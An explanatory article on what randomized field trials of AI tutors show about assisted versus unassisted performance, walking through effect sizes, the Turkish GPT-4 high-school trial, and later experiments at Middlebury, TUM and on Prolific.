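# What randomized field trials of AI tutors show about measuring the downstream effects of AI assistance

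## What tutoring trials measure

An AI tutor is a program that helps students study by explaining material, giving hints, commenting on their attempts and answering questions in conversation. It is now usually built on a large language model like those behind ChatGPT. A randomized field trial gives the tutor to randomly chosen students in their ordinary schools or courses and compares them with students who did not get it.

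Trials of AI tutors can measure assisted performance, which is how well students do a task while the AI is available, and unassisted performance, which is how well the same students do a comparable task without it. Assisted performance is easy to collect because the tutor's logs already contain it. Unassisted performance requires a separate test, but it is closer to what schools want from tutoring. A downstream effect is any change the assistance causes in what students can do, or go on to do, after the assisted task is over.

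### Performance and learning

Psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction between learning and performance. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of research on memory and motor skills, defines learning as the relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support later retention and use in new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and it fluctuates. One can change without the other, as in a 1930 experiment in which rats wandered a maze for ten days with no food at the end and seemed to learn very little. When food appeared on day 11, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had found food there every day.

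For tutoring, the reverse case matters more, in which students do well during practice but retain little. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a study in which people learned to follow a moving target with a joystick, some of them with another person physically guiding the movement. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later, the unguided group was ahead, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched. They report a similar reversal in mathematics. Students learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid, either one kind at a time or with the four kinds mixed together. Those who practiced one kind at a time solved more problems during practice but fewer a week later. A likely reason is that students solving a run of similar problems don't have to decide which method applies, as they do on a test.

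Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, show that which of two study methods works better can depend on when students are tested. They had 120 undergraduates read short passages about the sun and sea otters. Each student then reread one passage and, for the other, wrote down whatever they could remember, with no feedback. Students tested five minutes later recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had practiced recalling. Recall practice produced better results among students tested after two days (68% versus 54%) and after a week (56% versus 42%). The differences were larger in a second experiment, with 180 students. Those who spent four sessions reading got through the passage about 14 times and recalled 83% of it after five minutes and 40% after a week. Those who read for one session and then tried three times to recall the passage remembered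 71% after five minutes and 61% after a week.

Participants took the five-minute test without the passage, so it was unassisted, but the method that did better on it did worse a week later. This is the reason for a retention test, which is an unassisted test given days, weeks or months after the learning session.

In 1992, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork proposed an explanation for why easier practice would weaken retention. They distinguished two properties of a memory. Retrieval strength, which current performance reflects, is how easily a person can bring the memory to mind now, given the cues at hand. Storage strength, which long-term learning reflects, is how firmly the memory is connected to everything else the person knows. The theory's main claim is that the higher the retrieval strength at the moment of study, the less storage strength the study adds. A student who has just read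 a worked solution can reproduce it easily, and on this account going over it again adds little. A student who has half forgotten the method and has to reconstruct it gains more, but makes more mistakes along the way. Robert Bjork calls such obstacles "desirable difficulties".

Help can still benefit learning. Soderstrom and Bjork add that a difficulty stops being desirable when the learner cannot overcome it, for instance when an attempt to recall something fails. The review *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* argues that the benefit of difficulty may also depend on how heavily the material loads working memory, which varies with its complexity and with what the learner already knows. A beginner stuck on a problem with many interacting parts may learn more from being shown the answer than from continuing to struggle. So the theory gives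 a reason to suspect that an AI tutor could raise practice scores and lower later ones, but it can't predict which tutors will do so, or for which learners.

Developers of AI tutors can also use two cheaper measurements, but neither shows whether students learn. One is a tutor benchmark, which gives the model a fixed set of tasks, such as diagnosing a written error or answering a question with a good hint. Graders or an automatic marking scheme then score the replies. The score describes only the model's output. Any student in the benchmark is a piece of text or a simulation, so the score doesn't show what a real student could do the following week.

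A satisfaction survey records students' impressions, and people are poor judges of their own learning. In Roediger and Karpicke's second experiment, the students who only reread a passage were the most confident that they would remember it in a week, but they remembered the least. They rated their confidence at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 4.0 for those who had practised recalling the passage three times. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a study of British postal workers learning a new keyboard task, in which those on a spread-out schedule retained the skill better but were less satisfied with their training because they felt they were falling behind. Surveys can still show that students will refuse to use a tutor, just as benchmarks can show that it gets the algebra wrong. But to observe a later change in students, researchers have to test them later, without the tutor, and know what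 they would have scored if they had not used it.

### The parts of a trial

It is hard to isolate the effect of a tutor when students choose whether to use it. Those who do may be keener than their classmates, or further behind, and either difference would affect their exam results regardless of the tutor. If a lottery decides who gets the tutor instead, the two groups are alike on average in motivation, prior knowledge and everything else, including things nobody measured. A later gap between them that is too large to put down to chance is then an effect of the tutor.

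Many school trials use cluster randomization, which assigns whole classes, grades or instructors instead of individual students. They do this because a teacher can't easily run a lesson in which only half the class has the tutor, and because classmates share answers and log-ins. Cluster randomization makes the results less precise. Students with the same teacher tend to do well or badly together, so 20 classes of 30 provide less information than 600 students assigned individually.

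Every result also depends on what the students without the AI tutor do instead. *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) gives an example from early childhood education. In an early trial of the Perry Preschool programme, almost all the comparison children stayed at home, whereas in the later trial of Head Start, the US federal preschool programme, most of the comparison children also attended a centre. That is one reason Perry looks more effective. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) points out that some trials compare the AI with an active alternative, such as note-taking or a well-designed class, so their results measure the AI's value relative to that alternative. Contractor and Reyes also note that students in many trials decide how long to study, and learning slightly less in half the time is different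 from learning less in the same time.

Not everyone who gets a tutor uses it. The usual headline figure is the intention-to-treat effect, the average difference between everyone assigned the tool and everyone not assigned it, whether or not they used it. Dropping the non-users would undo the random assignment, because the remaining users would be a self-selected group. Researchers can also estimate the effect of participation, which adjusts the intention-to-treat effect for incomplete take-up. The two estimates can differ substantially. Kraft cites a trial of intensive maths tutoring in Chicago high schools in which the offer of tutoring raised achievement by 0.13 standard deviations and receiving it raised achievement by 0.23. A head teacher deciding whether to buy a tool for a whole school mostly needs the intention-to-treat effect.

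Those figures are effect sizes. A standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of scores around their average; when scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students fall within one SD of the mean. Dividing by it puts tests with different scales into a common unit:

effect size = (mean of the tutor group − mean of the comparison group) ÷ SD of the scores

Researchers have to choose which group's SD to use. When no scores from before the trial exist, Kraft prefers the comparison group's, because tutoring may have changed the spread of scores in the tutored group. The choice can change the result. The Chicago effect falls from 0.23 SD to 0.19 when the researchers use the national spread of scores, which is wider than the spread among the students in the trial.

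### A worked example

Suppose a school has 200 pupils learning to solve equations. A lottery gives 100 of them an AI tutor for four weeks of practice, and the other 100 do the same problems with their textbook and notes. A week after the practice ends, all 200 sit an exam without a tutor. Practice and exam scores both run from 0 to 100, and each has a standard deviation of 20 in the comparison group.

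| | Tutor group | Comparison group | Difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems (tutor group has the AI) | 80 | 65 | +15 | +0.75 SD |
| Exam a week later (no AI for anyone) | 52 | 56 | −4 | −0.20 SD |

Both rows come from the same pupils. The tutor greatly improved their practice scores but harmed their exam performance. These results are compatible because the practice score measures how well the pupil and the tutor do together, while the exam measures how well the pupil does alone.

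"Harm" here means doing worse than the comparison group. Suppose both groups had scored 40 on a similar exam before the four weeks began. The tutor group would then have improved by 12 points and the comparison group by 16. Anyone who followed only the tutor group would miss the 4-point loss and conclude that the tutor had worked.

Suppose 25 of the 100 pupils given the tutor never opened it. Their scores stay in the average, so −4 points is the intention-to-treat effect. If having an account made no difference to those 25, the whole gap comes from the other 75, and the effect of participation is −4 ÷ 0.75, or about −5.3 points (−0.27 SD).

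### How large is a large effect?

Researchers long called an effect of 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, a convention that the psychologist Jacob Cohen based on a handful of laboratory studies in the 1960s. Kraft argues that this convention is misleading in education. He collected 1,942 effects on standardized achievement tests from 747 randomized trials of education programmes and found a median of 0.10 SD. He proposes calling effects below 0.05 SD small and those of 0.20 SD or more large. By about age ten, pupils gain 0.40 SD or less in a school year from all causes, so an effect of 0.20 SD equals at least half a year's gain. Kraft's later article, *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (2023), reports that 36% of the effects in such trials fall below 0.05 SD.

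Human tutoring does much better than the typical programme. *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) pooled 89 randomized studies and found an average effect of 0.288 SD. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 trials and found a higher average, 0.42 SD. But among larger US programmes evaluated with third-party standardized tests, the average was 0.21 SD for those with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. Larger programmes tend to give each student less tutoring and in bigger groups, and there is evidence that they often carry out the plan less well.

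In the early 1980s, doctoral students of Benjamin Bloom at the University of Chicago reported a much larger effect from tutoring, 2 SD. Kraft and colleagues note that technologists such as Mark Zuckerberg and Sal Khan have cited this figure. The experiments were small, lasted three to four weeks, and tested students on the topics the tutors had taught, probability and cartography. Effects on tests that researchers design around a programme are often two to four times as large as effects on broad state tests, according to Kraft's 2020 article. A 0.3 SD gain on a quiz written by an AI tutor's developers therefore doesn't show that the tutor matches human tutoring that raises state exam scores by 0.3 SD.

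### The evidence so far

Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, which keeps a repository of research on AI in schools, provides the broadest count of studies. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), the hub's review dated 10 November 2026, counts 52 papers with strong causal evidence, up from 20 in its March 2026 review. Most are randomized trials, and the rest are quasi-experiments, which compare carefully chosen groups without random assignment. Forty-two of the papers are about tools for students, including a Turkish high-school trial in which a standard chatbot raised practice grades and lowered exam scores.

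The repository gained 868 papers published between October 2025 and June 2026, of which 201 were trials or quasi-experiments. A language model rated most of these on eight criteria, following the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government body that vets education research. The criteria included whether the groups were comparable at the start and whether the outcome measure was reliable. Stanford researchers read 97 papers themselves and kept 32. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the automated rating may have excluded good studies, and that a repository that draws mainly on preprints will miss some journal articles.

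Most of the new papers among the 52 cover university students. Only five of the new papers on student tools report studies in US primary or secondary schools, up from none in the March review. Few studies followed students for long. Some of the US studies found that gains were still there three days to a week later, and one Brazilian experiment tested its students after 45 days. Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether AI tools can produce long-term learning gains.

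## The Turkish high-school trial

The Turkish trial in the Stanford review took place at a large high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for nearly 1,000 maths students. Some practised with a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Others used a GPT-4 tutor with guardrails, instructed to give hints and withhold finished answers. A comparison group had only their textbook and notes. Both AI groups scored far higher than the comparison group during practice. On an exam without AI, the plain-chatbot group scored lower than the comparison group, and the tutor group scored about the same.

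The team, most of them at the University of Pennsylvania, had described the trial in detail in a July 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The published version has the same headline figures but adds "without guardrails" to the title. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton, the online magazine of the university's business school, that the team was drawn to the question because many teachers were struggling with students who copied homework answers.

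### Classes, sessions and paired problems

About fifty classes in grades 9, 10 and 11 took part. Each had four 90-minute sessions during the semester, covering about 15% of its maths curriculum. Grade 9 worked on logic, sets and divisibility, for example, and grade 10 on combinations, probability and functions. Özge Kabakcı, a co-author and former head of the school's maths department, led the writing of the materials, which followed the national syllabus.

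Each session began with an ordinary lesson. The teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied and solved an example or two on the board. Students then worked through practice problems for up to 40 minutes, the only phase that differed between the groups. The session ended with an exam of about half an hour, with books and laptops closed. Marks from both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, which gave them a reason to try on the exam but also to get the practice answers right by whatever means they had.

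Each exam problem had a close counterpart in the practice set. In the first grade 11 session, students practised finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. On the exam they had to find the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. Both problems require reading a slope off an equation, but the answer to one doesn't help solve the other. Some pairs differed more. Grade 10 students practised counting the ways to split 12 people into three teams of four, and the exam problem was to split 15 people into three teams of five called A, B and C. Once the teams are named, swapping all the members of two teams produces a new arrangement, so a student who had only memorised the practice solution would get the exam problem wrong.

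The school already placed students in classes at random, except in its honours classes, which the researchers left out of their main analysis. The researchers then assigned each class to one group for all four sessions. They had only 52 laptops and some lessons overlapped, so they used an optimisation program to randomise the classes within the limits of the timetable. The main sample has 839 students: 320 in the comparison group, 242 with the plain chatbot and 277 with the guarded tutor. Over the four sessions they produced 2,848 pairs of practice and exam marks. Graduate students from two Turkish universities marked the papers blind, using the teachers' rubric, so that teachers' expectations of their own students could not affect the marks.

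### Two tutors on the same model

Bastani and colleagues called the plain chatbot GPT Base and the guarded one GPT Tutor. Students in both groups kept their textbook and notes and got a laptop that they could use only for the tutoring site. They chose a practice problem from a list and typed messages in a chat window like ChatGPT's. The two tutors differed only in the prompt, the instructions, hidden from students, that GPT-4 received before the conversation.

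The GPT Base prompt was a few sentences long. It contained the problem and an instruction to help the student through it, followed by "Please follow the student's instructions carefully." A student who asked for the answer therefore usually got a full solution.

The GPT Tutor prompt was about a page long. It instructed GPT-4 to ask for the student's work so far before helping, start with as little information as possible, and reveal at most the next step. GPT-4 was never to provide the full solution, even if the student tried to override the instructions. Teachers also supplied the correct solution to each problem, with common mistakes and advice on responding to them. For the parallel-line problem, they listed the steps to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 and a likely mistake, reading the slope of the original line as 2 instead of 2/3. If a student had made no progress, GPT-4 was to begin by asking what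 they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

GPT Tutor thus differed from GPT Base both in having the correct answers and in withholding them from students, so comparing the two can't show which change made the difference. The prompt also directed GPT-4 to say whether a student's proposed answer was correct. Students could therefore keep revising until GPT Tutor confirmed their answer, which would raise practice marks even if they understood the method no better.

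### From raw estimates to headlines

The researchers put all marks on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated the effects with a regression:

mark = β₁ × GPT Base + β₂ × GPT Tutor + β₃ × last year's grades + adjustments for session, grader, year group and teacher + error

GPT Base equals 1 for students in classes assigned the plain chatbot and 0 for everyone else, and GPT Tutor is defined the same way. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ are therefore intention-to-treat effects. Five class sessions went ahead without their assigned tutor because laptops arrived late, software failed or teachers had not realised an AI session was due. Excluding those sessions barely changes the estimates.

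| | Comparison mean | Effect of GPT Base | Effect of GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice (AI groups have their tutor) | 0.284 | +0.137 (+48%, +0.48 SD) | +0.361 (+127%, +1.26 SD) |
| Exam (no AI for anyone) | 0.321 | −0.054 (−17%, −0.19 SD) | −0.004 (−1%, −0.01 SD) |

The headline percentages are each effect divided by the comparison group's mean. For the GPT Base exam loss, that is 0.054 ÷ 0.321, or 17%. Dividing the same loss by the standard deviation (SD) of the comparison group's exam marks, 0.277, gives the −0.19 SD that Contractor and Reyes list for this trial.

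The 17% loss and the 0.19 SD loss are the same drop of 5.4 marks out of 100, though the percentage sounds more severe. The percentage is high partly because the exam was hard. Some of the problems came from university entrance exams, and the comparison group averaged only 32 marks. If the average had been 70, the same drop would have been less than 8%. The SD figure is low partly because students' marks varied so much, with a standard deviation almost as large as the average. If marks followed a bell curve, a loss of 0.19 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. The loss falls just short of a large effect on Kraft's scale, but that scale is for broad standardized tests, not for exams on a single topic that students practised minutes earlier.

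The 17% estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.022 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.01 to about 0.10, or 3% to 30% of the comparison mean. The estimate also depends on the method. Before the trial, the researchers registered a plan to compare the groups' average marks without the regression's adjustments. That comparison gives a loss of 0.035, which is 11% or about 0.13 SD. Controlling for students' survey answers gives 0.041, and including students who never completed the survey gives 0.069. GPT Base students did worse in all of these analyses, but the largest estimated loss was nearly twice the smallest.

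A recent reanalysis raises a more serious doubt, about whether GPT Base lowered exam marks. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reran the main regression on the released data, then applied methods designed for trials with few clusters, which here are classes. The usual formula tends to understate uncertainty when there are few classes, and this trial's main sample has about 43, probably only a dozen or so of them with GPT Base. Under the stricter methods, the evidence for a drop in exam marks is no longer statistically secure. The practice gains are too large to depend on the choice of method, and neither group's gain carried over to the exam. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that better practice marks need not mean better exam marks, but weaker evidence that GPT Base did harm.

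For GPT Tutor, the trial detected no difference between the two groups, but Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that this does not establish that the groups are equivalent. With the original standard error of 0.013, the data are compatible with effects from a loss of about 0.11 SD to a gain of about 0.08 SD. By Kraft's standards, a gain of 0.08 SD would be worth having if the tutor were cheap.

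### Weaker students caught up only in practice

Students whose grades the previous year were below the median gained more from GPT Base during practice (0.178) than those above it (0.101). The researchers also measured the spread of marks within each class, using an index that economists apply to market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of each student's share of the class's total marks, so it is high when a few students earn most of the marks.

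The index for practice marks was lower in classes with either tutor than in comparison classes, and GPT Tutor lowered it more. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since giving every student the same number of extra marks makes their shares of the total more equal. Bastani and colleagues found no significant difference in the spread of exam marks between either AI group and the comparison group, but a teacher who saw only the practice marks would have concluded that the weaker students were catching up.

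### Misleading answers or a crutch

GPT Base could have lowered exam marks in at least two ways. GPT-4 made many mistakes in school maths in 2023, so students may have learned wrong methods from it. Or they may have outsourced the work to it, copying solutions without doing the thinking that the practice was meant to provide. A more accurate model would fix the first problem but not the second.

To measure GPT-4's accuracy, the researchers gave it the GPT Base prompt and asked "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time. In 42% of replies it used the wrong method, which they called a logical error, and in 8% it used the right method but miscalculated. Because accuracy varied widely from problem to problem, the researchers could test whether GPT-4's mistakes or students' copying explained lower exam marks. If the mistakes had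 misled students, marks should have fallen most on problems whose practice counterparts GPT-4 tended to get wrong, whereas copying should have lowered marks even where GPT-4 was reliable.

The researchers reran the regression problem by problem, letting the effect of each tutor vary with GPT-4's error rates. They also controlled for the error rates themselves, because GPT-4 tended to fail on problems that students found hard too. For GPT Base, the estimates come to:

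effect on practice mark = 0.362 − 0.448 × logical error rate − 0.492 × arithmetic error rate

effect on exam mark = −0.035 − 0.029 × logical error rate − 0.099 × arithmetic error rate

An error rate of 1 means that GPT-4 always made that kind of error on the problem, and 0 that it never did. GPT Base raised marks by 0.362 on practice problems that GPT-4 always got right, about as much as GPT Tutor did. On problems where GPT-4's method was always wrong, GPT Base students did slightly worse than the comparison group (0.362 − 0.448 = −0.086). Arithmetic errors lowered their marks about as much as logical errors did, although high-school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch. Bastani and colleagues infer that students were copying answers without reading them closely.

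GPT-4's logical error rate had no detectable effect on exam scores. The coefficient is −0.029, with a standard error of 0.040, and the researchers take this as evidence against the idea that wrong methods had misled students. The result is suggestive, but too imprecise to be conclusive. The coefficient on arithmetic errors is larger and borderline significant. At GPT-4's average error rates, the exam regression gives a total loss of about 0.055, of which 0.035 would remain if GPT-4 never made a mistake. These point estimates attribute about two-thirds of the loss to something other than errors. But the standard error on the 0.035 is 0.027, so the loss on problems that GPT-4 always got right could be zero. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, treated the chatbot's mistakes as a possible contributing factor, which is consistent with the data.

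Students' messages provide more direct evidence of copying. The researchers used software to sort students' first messages about each problem into groups, then labelled the groups by hand. In the fourth session, 36% of first messages to GPT Base were requests for the answer, 26% repeated the question, and only 9% were requests for help. GPT Base already had the question, so repeating it was close to asking for the solution.

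In the first session, the most common first message in both groups was a repeat of the question (38% with GPT Base, 31% with GPT Tutor). By the fourth session, the most common first message to GPT Tutor was an attempted answer (24%), followed by a request for help (22%). GPT Tutor students also sent more messages per problem, and the time between their first and last messages was about two minutes longer than the GPT Base average of 15.5 minutes. Presumably they had learned that GPT Tutor would not give them the answer when asked.

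The messages don't show that copying lowered the marks of the students who copied, because students chose what to send, and those who asked for answers may already have been struggling. Three findings together give the crutch explanation stronger support. Students mostly asked for answers, their practice marks followed the chatbot's accuracy, and the exam loss was close to zero in the group whose tutor didn't give out solutions. But GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions, so the near-zero loss fits the misleading-answers explanation as well.

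### Limits of the trial

Students sat each exam minutes after practising, so the trial did not measure retention. If easy practice mainly weakens retention, as Robert Bjork's theory implies, an immediate exam would understate the harm from GPT Base. It could also miss a delayed benefit or harm from GPT Tutor. The researchers did not test whether the effects of the four sessions added up over the semester.

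Only the AI groups had laptops, so the estimates combine the effect of GPT-4 with any effect of logging in, typing mathematics or having a screen on the desk. Laptops alone probably did not cause the GPT Base loss, since GPT Tutor students had them too and did about as well as the comparison group. But if the laptops were distracting, they could have hidden a small benefit from GPT Tutor. A fourth group with laptops and a digital textbook, but no AI, would have separated the two effects.

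The school was also unusual. About 77% of the students had two parents with college degrees and 62% had a private tutor, so the comparison group may have had more help outside class than most teenagers get. The researchers found no difference in the exam effects between students with and without private tutors, but the trial had so few classes that they could easily have missed one. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, adds that chatbots were a novelty in 2023. Students who have since used them for years may have better habits, or may be more practised at getting answers from them.

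The model is also out of date, and a current one would answer nearly all of these problems correctly. Based on the regression estimates, a plain chatbot that never made mistakes would have raised practice marks by about 127%, as much as GPT Tutor did. The corresponding estimates for exam marks are too rough to support a prediction. Accurate answers would remove the risk of learning a wrong method, but they would also give students more reason to copy, particularly where practice counts towards the grade.

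The GPT Tutor result should trouble developers of AI tutors most. GPT Tutor had the solution to every problem, a teacher's notes on likely mistakes and instructions to make students do the work themselves, and it more than doubled practice marks. But students who practised with it did no better on the exam than students who used a textbook, though they believed they had done better. Alp Sungu, a co-author of the study, says in Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used A GPT-4 AI Tutor. They did Worse* that he had expected the GPT Tutor students to outperform the comparison group.

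One possible reason is that the comparison students had a good alternative to the tutor. They had just had a lesson on the topic, and they spent the practice period working through well-chosen problems using their notes. Another is the design of the tutor, which waited for students to ask for help and gave everyone the same problems in the same order. Sungu told Dolan that the team had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". A later trial by the same team, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found that choosing each student's problems individually raised exam scores by 0.15 SD.

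## Short experiments with an unassisted test

An ordinary chatbot can also help students learn, even if it will do their writing for them. In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes had 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont study an unfamiliar topic, about half of them with permission to use ChatGPT. Those with permission scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on a test without AI straight afterwards, and were still 0.21 SD ahead a week later.

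### A fixed amount of study time

Each student got one of three topics at random: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. They had up to 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay of about 500 words. Both groups received a short introductory text and could search the web. In the AI group's computer labs, a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o was already open in a browser tab. In the other labs, students were instructed not to use AI, and proctors watched for violations.

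Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, 205 of the students returned to take a ten-question test and write a new essay, again without help. The researchers had not told them that more tests were coming, and none reported studying for them. Each correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes.

The 35-minute cap limits differences in study time. Students could stop early, but most used the full 35 minutes. The comparison group studied for 32.6 minutes on average and the AI group for about 0.2 minutes less, so the AI group's gain came mostly from learning more per minute. In ordinary homework, many students would use AI to finish sooner, so Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that widespread use of AI would raise learning overall.

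The gains are also small in absolute terms. On the first test, the comparison group got 56.3% of the questions right and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or about a third of a question out of five. On the second test, the comparison group averaged 50.0% and the AI group scored 3.9 points higher. The lead nearly halved in points but fell less in SD, because scores on the longer second test were less spread out. The 95% confidence interval for the delayed effect runs from just below zero to about 0.44 SD. Around 30% of the students with permission never used the ChatGPT account. After adjusting for them, the estimated effect of participating is 0.41 SD immediately and 0.30 SD a week later.

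Cheating makes the immediate result less reliable. The share of students who later admitted using unauthorised help on the first test was about 10 percentage points higher in the AI group. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody admitted cheating on the second test and the proctors saw none, so the delayed result is more trustworthy, though it is only borderline significant.

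The essay results were similar. Graders who didn't know which group a student was in rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 SD higher. Some of that gain came from ChatGPT's own prose, since a detector flagged 22 percentage points more of the AI group's text as machine-written. In the second essays, which everyone wrote unaided, the difference in flagged text disappeared. The AI group still scored 0.24 SD higher, though the interval again just included zero.

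### Explanation and ghostwriting

To explain how one chatbot could both help and harm, Contractor and Reyes use a simple model. A student puts effort into research, meaning reading and searching, and into writing:

knowledge = a × research effort + b × writing effort

essay quality = writing effort + c × knowledge

The constants a, b and c are positive. Without AI, even a student who cares only about the essay learns something, because writing it adds to knowledge and knowledge improves the essay. A chatbot that explains things raises a, so the student learns more from each minute of reading. If a chatbot writes the essay, the essay's quality no longer depends on the student's work, so the student has no reason to work except an interest in the knowledge itself, and learns less. The higher test scores imply that, on average, the benefit of better explanations outweighed the lost effort.

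The model also predicts that students who have the AI write for them will submit better essays but lose that advantage when they write alone. To check this, a research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and sorted the students by how they used it. The table compares each type of user with the whole comparison group, in standard deviations (SD).

| Main use of ChatGPT | Students | First test (no AI) | First essay (AI available) | Test a week later (no AI) | Essay a week later (no AI) |
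|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and feedback | 46 | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Writing the essay | 7 | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The bottom row fits the prediction, but it describes only seven students, and the 95% interval around their −0.24 SD runs from a loss of about 1 SD to a gain of about half an SD. Students also chose how to use ChatGPT, and these seven, who had it write the essay for them, may have cared less about the topic from the start. They spent about 15% less time studying than the students who asked for explanations, so the cap did not equalise study time. The 20 students who had ChatGPT both explain and write did about as well a week later as those who mainly asked for explanations, which does not fit well with the idea that any ghostwriting is harmful. Experiments that assign students a way of using the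 AI can test the prediction properly.

### Better programs, no extra knowledge

At the Technical University of Munich, Patrick Bassner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in an introductory programming course and found no effect on learning. Students had 90 minutes to write a Java program that adds up numbers by splitting the work among several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time). One group had ChatGPT, which would write the whole solution on request. A second had Iris, a tutor built at the university that gives hints but not full solutions. A third had only ordinary web resources.

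Both AI groups wrote much better programs than the comparison group. According to Iris' *Study Results* page, the average score on the exercise was 71.8% with ChatGPT, 57.5% with Iris and 29.9% with neither, which gives effects of 1.10 SD for ChatGPT and 0.76 SD for Iris. On the knowledge test, which students took without AI, all three groups improved on their pre-exercise scores by similar amounts. Contractor and Reyes put the difference from the comparison group at −0.01 SD for ChatGPT and −0.07 SD for Iris. A separate test of code comprehension showed no significant difference either.

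The very large gain in assisted performance did not raise scores on the unassisted test, but it did not detectably lower them either. Students who could get a finished program from ChatGPT learned about as much as students who struggled and mostly failed. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), a summary from TUM EdTech, the university's education-technology centre, argues that the smooth progress students felt with unrestricted AI hides "less learning", but the test scores do not support that claim.

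Iris raised intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake, by 0.55 SD relative to no AI. The increase with ChatGPT was smaller (0.32 SD) and not significant. The summary also credits this benefit to Iris alone, but the difference between the two tools was not significant, so the trial can't show that the hints caused the increase. Nobody followed up to see whether the more motivated students later learned more.

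The trial started with 452 students, and the researchers analysed 275 after applying quality filters. If the filters removed more weak students from one group than from another, the comparison could overstate or understate the difference in knowledge scores.

### Skipping the problem

Some experiments do find losses. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Participants worked on fraction problems in two experiments and answered reading questions like those on the SAT, the US college admissions test, in a third. The AI group had a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the assistant already had the solution to each problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers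 removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems, though the instructions had said it would not always be available.

| Experiment | People analysed | Test problems solved (AI group / comparison) | Effect | Test problems skipped (AI group / comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 SD | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 SD | 10% / 7% |
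| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 SD | 8% / 1% |

The second fractions experiment is the most reliable. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers, so this removed 26% of the comparison group but only 3% of the AI group, which left more people who were bad at fractions in the AI group. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a short pretest taken without AI, which removed about 12% of each group. The AI group's loss was less than half as large as in the first experiment, but it remained among people who had solved all three pretest problems (78% for the AI group against 85% for the comparison group).

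Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of reduced persistence, because participants could attempt every problem without penalty for a wrong answer. The AI group skipped more often in all three experiments, although the difference in the second was small enough to be due to chance. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and the extra skips could account for about half of the drop in solved problems in each experiment, so some of the apparent loss of ability may be reduced effort.

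The reason people put in less effort is less clear. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. But participants earned a flat fee whether or not their answers were correct, so those who had just lost the AI had an obvious reason to click "skip". To make the groups' experience more alike, the later experiments gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples or reading tips and then removed it too, though losing the sidebar was presumably less annoying than losing GPT-5.

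As at Middlebury, results differed by type of use. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group reported that they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. The 12% who reported not using the AI at all solved 89%. These differences may not be effects of the type of use, since the people who didn't use the AI did much better than the comparison group, which had also worked without it. The pretest showed no significant difference between the types of user, but it had only three easy problems and could well have missed differences in skill or diligence.

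### Why the results differ

All of these researchers took the AI away before the test, so doing that can't explain why some found gains and others losses. One likely reason is that participants differed in how much they had to learn. The Middlebury students knew almost nothing about gene editing, so a chatbot could teach them a lot. Most of Liu and colleagues' participants could already do fractions, so the AI had little to explain to them, and using it mainly meant missing the practice. One of the three fraction problems on the test was identical to a practice problem that the comparison group had worked through unaided minutes earlier.

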